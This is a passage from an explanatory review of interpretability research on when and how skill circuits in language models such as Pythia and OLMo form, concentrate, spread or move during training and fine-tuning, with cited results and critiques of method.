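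During training, Pythia-1B kept many of the same neurons but connected them to the output through a different head. To find out which head a neuron feeds, Yao and colleagues altered the neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change while blocking it from reaching one head. Any part of the effect that vanished must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through the leading head in layer 15. Later, many worked through both that head and the one in layer 13, and by the end most used the layer 13 head.

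In the finished Pythia-1B, the circuit of 18 neurons and one head works in three stages:

1. Ten neurons at the subject word, in layers 1 to 12, detect plurals. One in layer 9, for instance, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns but about −0.1 on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns.
2. The head in layer 13 carries this signal to the position before the verb.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Three favour the correct form and five oppose it.

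The circuit also works outside the sentences that Yao and colleagues used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It fails when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where its sufficiency drops to 42%.

The 555 neurons at step 2,000 are best compared with 31 in the finished model, a figure that counts neurons at the subject word alone. The 18 neurons aren't directly comparable because Yao and colleagues chose them partly by hand from 21 candidates, pruned the ones that made little difference, and didn't attempt the same for an early checkpoint.

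The finished skill looks even more compact when analyzed in terms of directions. The head in layer 13 writes a vector of 256 numbers, and a single direction in that vector carries nearly all of the head's effect on agreement. Ablating that direction cuts the agreement gap by 71%, while ablating the rest of the vector slightly increases it. Yao and colleagues ran this analysis on the finished model. If the leading head at step 2,000 also used a single direction, the skill was already compact in this sense, however many neurons fed into it.

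### Semantic roles and other tasks

Agreement could be a special case. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, tracked a different linguistic skill through training. A semantic role is the part a word plays in an event, such as the location or the instrument. After "The courier delivered the package to the", a model should predict a destination such as "office", but after "The courier delivered the package with the", it should predict an instrument such as "truck". The study covers eight roles and keeps only sentence pairs where the model gets both versions right.

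At each checkpoint, Aljaafari and colleagues estimated the effect of every connection by gradient attribution and kept the 200 with the highest scores. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the top 20 components held 89–92% of the attribution for the four roles they examined most closely. The circuits had 29–54 components early in training and 31–36 at the end. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the circuits are highly localized and form by gradual refinement, without the sudden transition seen in grokking.

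The 89–92% is weaker evidence of concentration than it looks, because it is a share of the attribution within the selected circuit and excludes everything outside the top 200 connections. A final circuit has only 31 to 36 components, so any 20 of them would hold roughly 60% if all contributed equally. Pythia-1B has 144 heads and MLP layers in total, so 20 components are about one in seven.

The cap of 200 connections is a bigger problem, because it prevents the study from showing that a diffuse skill became compact. A skill that depended on 2,000 weak connections at an early checkpoint would still produce a circuit of 200. The change in the number of components shows only that the same number of connections came to link fewer heads and layers. This didn't happen for every role. At least one circuit grew, since the smallest early circuit had 29 components and every final circuit had at least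 31.

There is also a conflict about the order of events. The text says that a circuit's structure settles before the model comes to depend on it. The published times for Pythia-1B mostly suggest the reverse:

| Role | Step at which ablation consistently harms performance | Step at which the main components stabilize |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | 1,000 |
| Instrument | 32 | 128 |
| Path | 64 | 1,000 |
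| Location | 128 | 128 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 |
| Source | 512 | 5,000 |
| Topic | 512 | 5,000 |
| Beneficiary | Never | 50,000 |

In six roles, the model came to depend on the circuit before the circuit's structure settled. For location, both happened at the same time, and the beneficiary circuit never met the criterion for dependence. The claim in the text fits the much smaller Pythia-14M better, where structure settled first in three of the four roles analysed.

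The early times in the table are hard to believe, although the table, taken at face value, agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that a model can use a skill well before its circuit settles. At step 0, Pythia-1B was untrained, so no circuit could have been indispensable for a skill. At step 512, it had not yet learned even subject-verb agreement. The method probably detected something other than an understanding of roles.

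The evidence for gradual change is weak for a similar reason. Aljaafari and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the concentration of attribution over time and estimated the step at which the slope changed. For the time role, the best estimate was step 5,000, with a 95% interval from 128 to 114,000. For the instrument role, it was step 50,000, which lies outside its own interval of 128 to 10,000. They take the wide intervals as proof that there was no abrupt transition, but noisy measurements at a limited number of checkpoints could produce equally wide intervals even if there was one.

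A study of another model family got a different result, though it used a different measure. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified a circuit for each example of a task and measured how much of it recurred in at least half of the examples. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with saved checkpoints, this reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training. We would expect reuse to start low if a new skill were an unstable mixture of different mechanisms for different sentences.

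Still, the high early reuse need not come from a compact skill. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so there may have been little skill to find, and the recurring components may be ones it uses for every kind of text. Li and Subramani found such components in finished models from three other families. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers harmed the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did. With circuits of single neurons, ablating the task's own circuit did far more harm, but few of its neurons recurred from one example to the next.

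### Why a circuit might shrink

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early agreement circuit forms partly by chance, from whatever features help with the task, and then acts as a scaffold for a sparser and more specialized circuit. They leave this hypothesis for later work to test.

Their data on which neurons stay in the circuit fit the idea only loosely. In Pythia-1B, 70 of the 83 neurons in the circuit at step 5,000 had already been in the much larger set at step 2,000. In the typical Pythia-410M run, the share was only about 60%, which is still far more than chance would produce. So the circuit was gaining neurons as well as losing them, even while it was shrinking fastest. From step 8,000 on, the smaller set usually lay almost entirely inside the larger one, which looks more like simple pruning.

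Overlap can't show that the early neurons helped the later circuit to form. Training may favour a few strong neurons over many weak ones, as weight decay does in some grokking experiments, and the early circuit may contribute nothing to the later one. One could test this by disabling, during training, the early neurons that don't end up in the final circuit. If the compact circuit then formed late or not at all, that would support the scaffold hypothesis.

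Another possibility is that early circuits are diffuse because the components have not yet taken on distinct jobs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, watched this happen in a small transformer with two layers, 16 attention heads and no MLPs, which they trained on ordinary text for about 50,000 steps. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how precisely training has to set the weights to keep the loss low. It is defined by

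λ = −log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], in the limit as ε approaches 0

where vol(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's. If the volume shrinks quickly as the tolerance ε gets stricter, λ is high and the weights hold a lot of information.

Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so λ = ½. Adding a second weight that affects the loss in the same way raises λ to 1, while adding one that has no effect leaves it at ½. So λ can be far lower than half the number of weights.

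The *refined* coefficient varies the weights of only one part of the model, such as a single head, and holds the rest fixed. It can also use the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code. Computing the volume exactly is impractical for a real network, so Wang and colleagues randomly perturb the head's weights, staying close to their trained values, and estimate λ from the average increase in loss. The estimate assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

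At first, the heads in each layer had similar coefficients. Their curves then diverged, and when Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by curve shape, the groups matched the heads' eventual functions. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule ended up with low coefficients. These included the induction heads, which detect a repeating sequence and predict its next token. Heads that had memorized many common word sequences ended up with high coefficients. Three more training runs gave similar results, although some produced only one induction head.

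Several heads changed function during training. At step 8,500, one head in the first layer helped complete fragments of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end, it mainly helped match brackets and quotation marks, together with a head in the second layer. Another head initially predicted "ago" after phrases such as "one year", but a head in the second layer later took over this function. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a simplified attention model, describes a comparable sequence in which all heads quickly learn the same easy signal, then slowly diverge to learn different ones.

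This gives some support to the idea that training builds specialized circuits out of general-purpose parts. But the coefficient measures how much information each head holds, not how many heads share a skill, so it can't show that any skill was diffuse. The induction heads even suggest that a skill can be more localized when it is new. In the main run, one of them formed several thousand steps before the other, so the ability to continue repeated sequences seems to have started in one head of the second layer and later spread to two.

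## The view that skills are compact as soon as they appear

Some skills need several parts of a network to work together, and the parts may be of little use separately. Such a skill would appear once the last part was in place, with no diffuse early form, and from then on a researcher could find it by disabling a handful of attention heads. A new skill would then be no harder to localize than an old one, and perhaps easier, because the network would not yet have built backup copies. The main evidence comes from induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

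### How an induction head works

Suppose an article mentions a "Zorvek Palin" and later mentions "Zorvek" again. A language model that never met the name in training can still predict "Palin", because the two words stood together earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this ability to two attention heads in different layers. If each word is one token, the steps are:

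1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the token that follows. The vector for "Palin" then carries the information that "Zorvek" came just before.
2. When "Zorvek" appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to the position that carries this information, which is the position of "Palin".
3. The induction head copies "Palin" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

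The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorized phrases. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing every head on repeated sequences of random tokens.

Olsson and colleagues connect induction heads with in-context learning, a language model's general ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measure this ability as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models of every size with at least two layers, most of this difference appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed about constant. Induction heads formed in the same window. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted the window, the heads and in-context learning shifted together.

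Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They found strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small models without MLP layers, but they rate the evidence for large models as medium and correlational. Thus, there is good evidence that induction heads are where models copy repeated sequences, but it is less certain that they are where in-context learning as a whole happens.

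A sudden jump in behaviour also doesn't prove that only a few heads are involved. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images and a third image to label, which came from the same class as one of the first two. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could only get the answer from the earlier labels. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while and then jumped to 99.99%.

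By then, all eight heads in the second layer had become induction heads to some degree. The strongest reached 98% accuracy with the other seven disabled, and those seven together reached about 98% with the strongest disabled. Ablating any single head except the strongest changed almost nothing, so testing heads by ablating them one at a time would have missed most of those that could perform the task.

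Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head active. It still learned the task, but more slowly. A network with eight heads spreads the skill over several of them, apparently because this speeds up learning. Singh and colleagues then held chosen activations at fixed values throughout training to separate three smaller mechanisms, which each improved smoothly and together produced the jump.

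### Circuits for four tasks

Tigges and colleagues made the first broad attempt to follow circuits through the training of language models. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks, and at each checkpoint they searched for the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the model's performance. The model had to make a verb agree with its subject, complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name, choose a pronoun that fits a name ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"), and complete a year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17") with a number above 32.

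In the name and year tasks, heads with recognizable functions appeared as performance rose. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to complete years followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time these heads take to form limits how early a model can learn the tasks.

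They also tested whether the name task kept the same algorithm after individual heads had changed. In the finished Pythia-160m, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice.
2. Another group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

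For each step of the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift dramatically at any checkpoint tested, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the ratios were computed only for checkpoints at which all the expected types of head were already present. The algorithm was stable once it had formed, but the models could have used a more diffuse method before then.

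Circuit size is more direct evidence. Some circuits stayed about the same size and others fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern by task or model. If new skills generally started out diffuse, the circuits should have begun large and shrunk. The clearest trend was that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

This result need not contradict the finding that the agreement circuit in Pythia shrinks from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen. Tigges and colleagues count an entire MLP layer as one component, so a layer with 500 important neurons adds no more to the size of a circuit than a layer with five. Circuit size could therefore stay level while the number of important neurons fell sharply. The study provides some evidence against general shrinkage among heads and layers, but little about neurons.

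### Early heads and final heads

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in about ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMoE sends each token through only some of its MLP networks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. The test input was 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair AB occurred once and A then appeared again. Xu scored every head by

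selectivity = attention to B / average attention to other positions

and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50. Recall is the share of the final circuit's heads that already pass this test at an earlier checkpoint.

| | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the final circuit | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens needed for two-thirds recall | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
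| Share of training at that point | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Tokens needed for full recall | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |
| Overlap of first and final circuits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

A researcher could therefore have found most of the final induction heads very early. Yet of all the heads in the first or final circuit, only about a third were in both. Both results can be true because early heads that later drop out reduce the overlap but not the recall.

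In Pythia-1B, five heads passed the test at 6 billion tokens, including two of the final three, so recall was 2/3. The other three early heads later dropped out and one new head joined. The early and final circuits therefore share two of six distinct heads, an overlap of 2/6. In OLMo, by contrast, heads joined but none dropped out, so an overlap of 1/3 means that the first circuit had only one of the final three heads.

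How compact the skill looks depends on the cutoff for counting a head. Under the stricter cutoff, it looks compact throughout, with five of Pythia's 128 heads at the start and three at the end. Xu also measured how selective heads appear to be for randomly chosen wrong positions, and 99% of those scores were below about 2. If we count every head that exceeds this noise level, 20 heads show induction at step 1,000, and between 33 and 43 do at later checkpoints. By this looser count, the number of heads that take some part in the skill grows with training, reaching about a quarter of the heads in the finished model.

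The strict cutoff also misses heads that matter. In OLMoE, one head's selectivity fell from 156 to 1, but ablating it at the end of training still cut accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. It had switched to detecting that the current token had occurred before, which is another step of the same skill. Ablating another head, which had detected repeated tokens all along and never passed the test for induction, cut accuracy by 3.2 points. These are large effects, because the finished models got only about 4–5% of the random sequences right. In Pythia, by contrast, the three heads that dropped out had left the circuit. Ablating them together cut accuracy by 10.2 points when the skill first appeared but had no effect at the end of training, when they mostly attended to the first token of the text regardless of content.

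Xu had only one training run per model, so different heads may become selective in another run. The finding that a few strongly selective heads appear early is more secure, since it held in all three models.

### The all-or-nothing account

Neither Xu nor Tigges and colleagues explain why a skill should be compact when it appears. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, offers a reason: a skill appears only when the last parts of its circuit align at the same moment, and a circuit with all but one of its parts earns no reward in training. If the parts align independently, with probabilities p₁ to p_K in any one attempt, then

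P(skill forms) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

If two parts are missing and each aligns in one attempt out of 100, both align in one out of 10,000. If one is already in place, the other aligns in one out of 100. The waiting time should therefore depend on how many parts are missing, not on how many the finished circuit has.

Dong tested this in small transformers on a parity task, in which the answer depends on K bits and any smaller set of those bits carries no information about it. When three parts were missing, the median waiting time was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. These times are fairly similar, as the theory predicts, but the estimates are imprecise, because all three 95% intervals include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. Dong also designed the task so that an incomplete circuit gives no benefit, so the results can't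 show whether real language skills work this way.

The evidence from language models is an ablation test. Dong examined Pythia models of three sizes at five checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 16,000, on seven skills that included agreement, counting and copying. For each combination, the procedure was:

1. Ablate the heads one at a time and list those that are individually necessary, meaning that the skill collapses without them.
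2. Keep the combination only if the model has the skill and the list contains at least two heads.
3. Compare the performance that remains after one listed head is ablated with the prediction for partial credit, which is 1 − 1/K for K heads.

With two to six heads on the list, partial credit predicts that 50–83% of the skill will remain. The median was 17%, and in all 32 combinations that Dong kept, less of the skill remained than predicted. Ablating a random head outside the list left performance intact.

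The selection in the first two steps largely guarantees this result. A head is listed because the skill collapses without it, so we should expect removing it to do more damage than an equal share would. A diffuse skill, carried by 50 heads that contribute 2% each, would have no individually necessary head, so Dong would have excluded it. Dong selected the 32 combinations from a stated total of 120, although three sizes, five checkpoints and seven skills make only 105. In the rest, the model lacked the skill or fewer than two heads were individually necessary.

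In roughly a quarter of the combinations, including some from early in training, at least two heads each had a very large effect. New skills can therefore be compact, but the test can't show how often they are, and it provides little evidence against partial credit.

Dong's forecasts are better evidence that some parts of a circuit can be located early. In five Pythia models, the induction-head score reached its halfway mark at about 1.24 times the training step at which the previous-token-head score reached its own. Dong then used this fixed ratio to predict when induction would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. In these models, a researcher could have found the previous-token heads, one part of the circuit, before the skill was detectable. The test was narrow because five of the six were Pythia variants trained on deduplicated data, but OLMo-1B, from another family,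 had almost the same ratio.

A ratio of 1.24 also suggests that the all-or-nothing step is small in real models. In the parity task, where no subset of the bits helps, adding one part multiplied the waiting time by more than 11. Dong accepts that real circuits form in stages, because parts that are useful on their own appear first. Dong applies the all-or-nothing rule only to the last step, so much of the circuit could still develop gradually on that account.

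The best time to localize a skill is soon after it appears, if Dong is right about what happens later. By the final checkpoint of the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, copying accuracy stayed at 95% whichever single head Dong removed, apparently because several heads could now do the same work.

### Following features with a crosscoder

A skill could also be compact in terms of features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations. To follow features through training, a researcher could train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and match the features across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that this matching is error-prone because autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

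Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid the problem with a crosscoder, a single network that they train on 32 checkpoints at once:

f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b)

â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t

Here a_t(x) is the activation for token x at checkpoint t, taken from one middle layer. The encoders E_t combine the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f(x), and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. The decoders D_t reconstruct each checkpoint's activation, â_t(x), from that shared list. The constants b and c_t are learned in training.

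Because all checkpoints share the list, the 500th feature is the same feature throughout. Column 500 of D_t gives its direction at checkpoint t, and the column's length, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present. Training penalizes long columns, so the norm falls close to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help to reconstruct the activation. To check this measure, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect individual features at each checkpoint. The probes made smaller errors where the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

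In both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, some features were present in the untrained network. These responded to particular tokens and mostly faded later. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for induction and broader context came mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

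The late induction features are surprising because induction heads form at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is before step 2,500 in Pythia. Perhaps the basic copying mechanism is complete by then, but the model is still learning to represent particular kinds of repetition. If so, a researcher who studies only heads could conclude that the skill is fully formed while its features are still developing.

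Ge and colleagues found that removing a few tens of a crosscoder's 98,304 features disrupted Pythia-160M's performance on agreement, name completion and repeated sequences, and that keeping only a few tens restored it. This held across checkpoints. The result supports compactness, but it concerns a single layer and the rest of the model was intact, so hundreds of neurons in earlier layers could still have contributed to those few features.

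A feature found early may also change later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which applies the same method to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, describes features that at first detect specific tokens and come to detect whole grammatical categories, even after accuracy has levelled off.

### Simple skills and familiar heads

Most of this evidence comes from simple, common skills. Repeated sequences occur in almost every kind of text, so a model is constantly trained to continue them. Tigges and colleagues chose their four tasks because small models can learn them, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may show different trends. Xu did not track any task that combines several types of head. A rare skill, or one that draws on many facts, could develop differently.

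Researchers also knew in advance what many of these circuits would look like. Xu's test identifies an induction head by its attention pattern, and Tigges and colleagues scored heads for functions that earlier work had described in other models. Dong's forecasts relied on the known role of previous-token heads. A test for a known pattern can find a few matching heads very early, even if much of the skill's computation happens elsewhere. Researchers looking for an unfamiliar skill would have no such pattern to test for.

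Dong's ablation procedure comes closest to a search without that knowledge, since it needs only a test of the model's behaviour. It recovered known circuits in 10 of 11 combinations of skill and model size. But those circuits consist of attention heads. For agreement in Pythia-1B, two heads already stood out at step 2,000, when the skill still depended on hundreds of neurons.

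## The view that skills spread or move as they mature

A model's circuits can keep changing long after it performs a skill well, as in Pythia, where new heads take over from some of the original agreement and induction heads. If skills also use more components over time, a mastered skill could be harder to localize than a new one. The most striking numbers for this view come from factual recall, where the count of active attention heads nearly quadrupled during training, though much of that growth may come from how the heads were counted.

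### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, as it learned facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". The study tested 160 facts of ten kinds, including capitals, company headquarters and film directors. The tests covered 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion.

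Patching a model of this size at so many checkpoints would have cost too much. Hakimi and colleagues instead used a method that Ferrando and Voita introduced in *Information Flow Routes* (2024). After an attention block, a token's vector y is the sum of the incoming vector and the contributions of all the heads. The importance of one term z is its share of the total closeness to y:

closeness(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

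importance(z) = closeness(z) / (sum of closeness over all terms)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. If y is the single number 4 and its terms are 3 and 1, their closeness scores are 3 and 1, so their importance is 75% and 25%. A term of −1 would score zero because it points away from the total. The method starts at the vector used to predict the next token, keeps every term whose importance exceeds a cutoff, and repeats this for the inputs to those terms. The terms it keeps form the route for that token.

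Hakimi and colleagues then grouped the heads into roles based on how often each head appeared in the routes. A head qualified for a role if it appeared in more than 10% of the relevant cases. If it qualified for several roles, they counted it only under the broadest one.

| Role | Where the head must appear | Heads early on | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any token of the sentence, averaged over all facts | 94 | 233 |
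| Entity | The subject and the answer, averaged over all facts | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | The answer, averaged over facts of one kind | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | The answer to a single fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | | 113 | 423 |

(The entity figures are the totals minus the other roles.) The share of all heads that were active rose from 11% to 41%. Relation-answer and fact-answer heads increased about ninefold in number, while general heads fell from 83% to 55% of active heads.

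The most specific heads were also the least stable. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head kept its role 95% of the time and a fact-answer head only 48%. Another 29% of fact-answer heads became inactive. At the last checkpoint before the final model, the fact-answer heads had an overlap of 0.2 with the final set. That checkpoint was at 838 billion tokens, with nearly 70% of training still to come, so the low overlap doesn't show that turnover continued until the end of training.

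### Narrower heads, wider skill

By the same counts, recall spreads to more heads as it develops and also becomes more specialized, because more heads contribute to only one kind of fact or even to a single fact. These changes are compatible, since the total number of heads involved can grow while individual heads have narrower roles.

The number of heads to locate therefore depends on the target. In the final model, a short list might cover the heads behind "Ottawa", but factual recall in general would involve several hundred. A search with poorly chosen test facts would miss many of the specialist heads.

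### Could the cutoff produce the growth?

A fixed cutoff ignores every contribution below it, however many there are. Suppose an attention block has 32 heads and the cutoff is 4%, the value Ferrando and Voita used in one GPT-2 example. Early in training, each head supplies 1% of the total for every fact and the incoming vector supplies the other 68%, so no head counts as active. Later, each fact relies on four heads that supply 8% each, and different facts rely on different heads. Across all the facts, the number of heads counted as active can then rise from 0 to 32, even though the number contributing to each fact has fallen from 32 to four.

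Counting across facts adds to the problem. Most answers are only a few tokens long, so a head qualifies as a fact-answer head if it appears once, and it has 160 chances to do so. A head that appeared at random in 0.1% of the answer routes would have about a 15% chance of qualifying, and at 1% the chance would be 80%. A small rise in sporadic appearances could therefore add many heads, and these would also come and go between checkpoints.

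Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cutoff may introduce bias, though they report that moving it within a reasonable range did not change the trends. This makes it less likely that the growth depends on the exact value of 10%. But any fixed cutoff would miss an early skill made up of many faint contributions. A better check would be to count how many heads are needed to supply 80% of the total importance for one fact at each checkpoint.

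Nearly half of the growth (139 of 310 heads) came from general heads, which may have little to do with recall. When Ferrando and Voita applied the method to name completion in GPT-2 small, the routes contained the heads that patching had identified, plus several that appeared for almost any sentence. Subtracting the results for a similar sentence that didn't require the skill removed these extra heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, also notes that flow routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components than patching does. Hakimi and colleagues didn't subtract results for a comparison sentence or ablate the heads to see whether recall suffered.

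The early count was also taken when the model didn't yet know many of the facts. Hakimi and colleagues chose facts that the final model answers confidently. Accuracy reached 80% after about 104 billion training tokens for places and similar answers, and after 293 billion for people's names. Before then, many of the routes produced wrong guesses. More heads contribute visibly to these sentences late in training, but the study doesn't establish whether recall itself became more diffuse.

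### New facts in a trained model

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) taught new facts to four models that had already completed their original training. This separated how long a model had been learning a skill from how long it had been trained overall. The models had 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The facts, such as where a person lived and worked, came from biographies of 50,000 people, most of them invented.

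At each checkpoint, Ou and colleagues scored the model's connections by gradient attribution and kept a fixed number of them, such as 8,000 in GPT-2 small. They measured how evenly importance was shared with the entropy

H = −Σ P(e) · log P(e)

where P(e) is connection e's share of the circuit's total importance. With natural logarithms, exp(H) is an effective number of connections. It equals 8,000 if all are equally important and approaches 1 if a single connection dominates.

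Entropy fell in every model, quickly during a period Ou and colleagues call formation and then more slowly during one they call optimization. In GPT-2 small, the shift between the two came at epoch 7 of 25. During formation, heads that extract a person's attributes appeared in the middle and later layers. During optimization, the set of connections stabilized, but performance continued to improve as earlier layers came to represent the people in more detail.

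Importance became more concentrated as the facts were learned, even though the model was not new. This is weak evidence that new skills start out diffuse. Before a model has learned the facts, attribution scores may be mostly noise, so entropy would start high even if the skill were not diffuse. The circuits also could not have grown, because the number of connections was fixed.

The evidence that circuits move is better. Ou and colleagues took the sets of connections found at different stages of training and tested each set throughout training. By the end of training, sets found after the shift to the optimization phase performed 54% better on average than sets found before it. In another experiment, more than 60% of the circuit's connections changed when they continued training GPT-2 small on new biographies.

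The study also tests weak skills, which few studies do. The models had learned facts that appeared once in the training data much less well than facts that appeared more than five times. Yet circuits found with the rare facts worked about as well on the common facts as circuits found with the common ones. A weakly learned fact can apparently be localized when it uses the same parts of the model as well-learned facts. But the circuits were large (a quarter of all connections in GPT-2 small), so two of them could easily have shared the important parts.

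### Circuits that shift during fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Some methods first locate the components that carry a skill and then train only those, to protect the model's other abilities. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the located components still carry the skill once training is under way.

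They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on one task at a time, usually while also training the model to preserve its performance on a set of science questions. Their components were weight matrices within attention heads and MLP layers. They tracked each circuit with two measures:

- *Circuit distance* is the sum, over all connections, of the absolute change in each connection's causal effect since the start of fine-tuning.
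- *Circuit stability* is the rank correlation between two circuits found in the same model from different random samples of the task.

Chen and colleagues compared three tasks on which Mistral-7B was initially less than 40% accurate with three on which it was more than 70% accurate. They also repeated the test with 500 examples from the stronger tasks that the model already answered correctly. Averaged over the three tasks in each group, the results were:

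| Initial accuracy | Distance, attention (×10⁻⁵) | Distance, MLP (×10⁻⁵) | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Above 70% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Circuits for mastered skills moved even when the model had nothing left to learn from the examples, but circuits for initially weak skills moved more. For the weak skills, two samples of the same task also gave noticeably different rankings of the connections, which is direct evidence that these skills were harder to localize. Accuracy on the weak tasks rose by 30 to 39 points during fine-tuning, so the skills were partly new as well as weak. The two groups also contained different tasks (arithmetic and Boolean logic in one, sentiment and pronouns in the other), so the type of task may explain some of the difference.

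Poor stability also inflates the measured distance, because noise can look like movement. Chen and colleagues don't report the distance between two measurements of an unchanged model, so it is unclear how much of the 1.64 is real movement.

Their practical test avoids this difficulty. They located components for arithmetic and fine-tuned only those, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen components. Locating the components before fine-tuning gave almost no benefit. Across sets of 500 to 4,000 components, final accuracy was 71–76% with the located components and 72–75% with the random ones.

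This might mean that the map was out of date, or that it was never a good guide to where training should act. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, because fine-tuning the original model worked better when they used components located in a version that had already been fine-tuned. Attention circuits usually moved more than MLP circuits. Biological knowledge depends more on MLP layers, and in a test on removing it, located components had a slight advantage over random ones. A map of factual knowledge may therefore stay useful for longer than a map of a skill that relies on attention.

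### Larger models are a separate matter

Skills can also spread because the model is larger, which is easy to mistake for an effect of training time. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied how models represent who did what to whom. They disabled each attention and MLP layer in turn and counted how many it took to account for 80% of the total effect on recognizing the agent, whoever performs the action.

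| Model | Layers needed for 80% | All attention and MLP layers | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest custom model (0.4 million parameters) | 2.3 | 4 | 58% |
| Largest custom model (57 million) | 7.3 | 16 | 46% |
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | 11.3 | 24 | 47% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | 21.3 | 48 | 44% |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models represent roles in a more distributed way. This is true in absolute terms, since an analyst must examine about nine times as many layers in GPT-2 medium as in the smallest model. But relative to model size, the skill became slightly more concentrated.

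Their single-neuron results are also mixed. Ablating the neurons most selective for agents cut the agent score by 9.4 points in GPT-2 small but by only 0.8 in GPT-2 medium, and Pythia models showed a similar decline. For neurons selective for expressions of time, the effect grew from 0.5 points in GPT-2 small to 3.9 in GPT-2 medium. The selection stopped at 20 neurons per layer, which in the custom models is about one neuron in 26 at the smallest size and one in 154 at the largest. Some of the apparent spreading may therefore reflect the ablation removing a smaller share of each layer in larger models.

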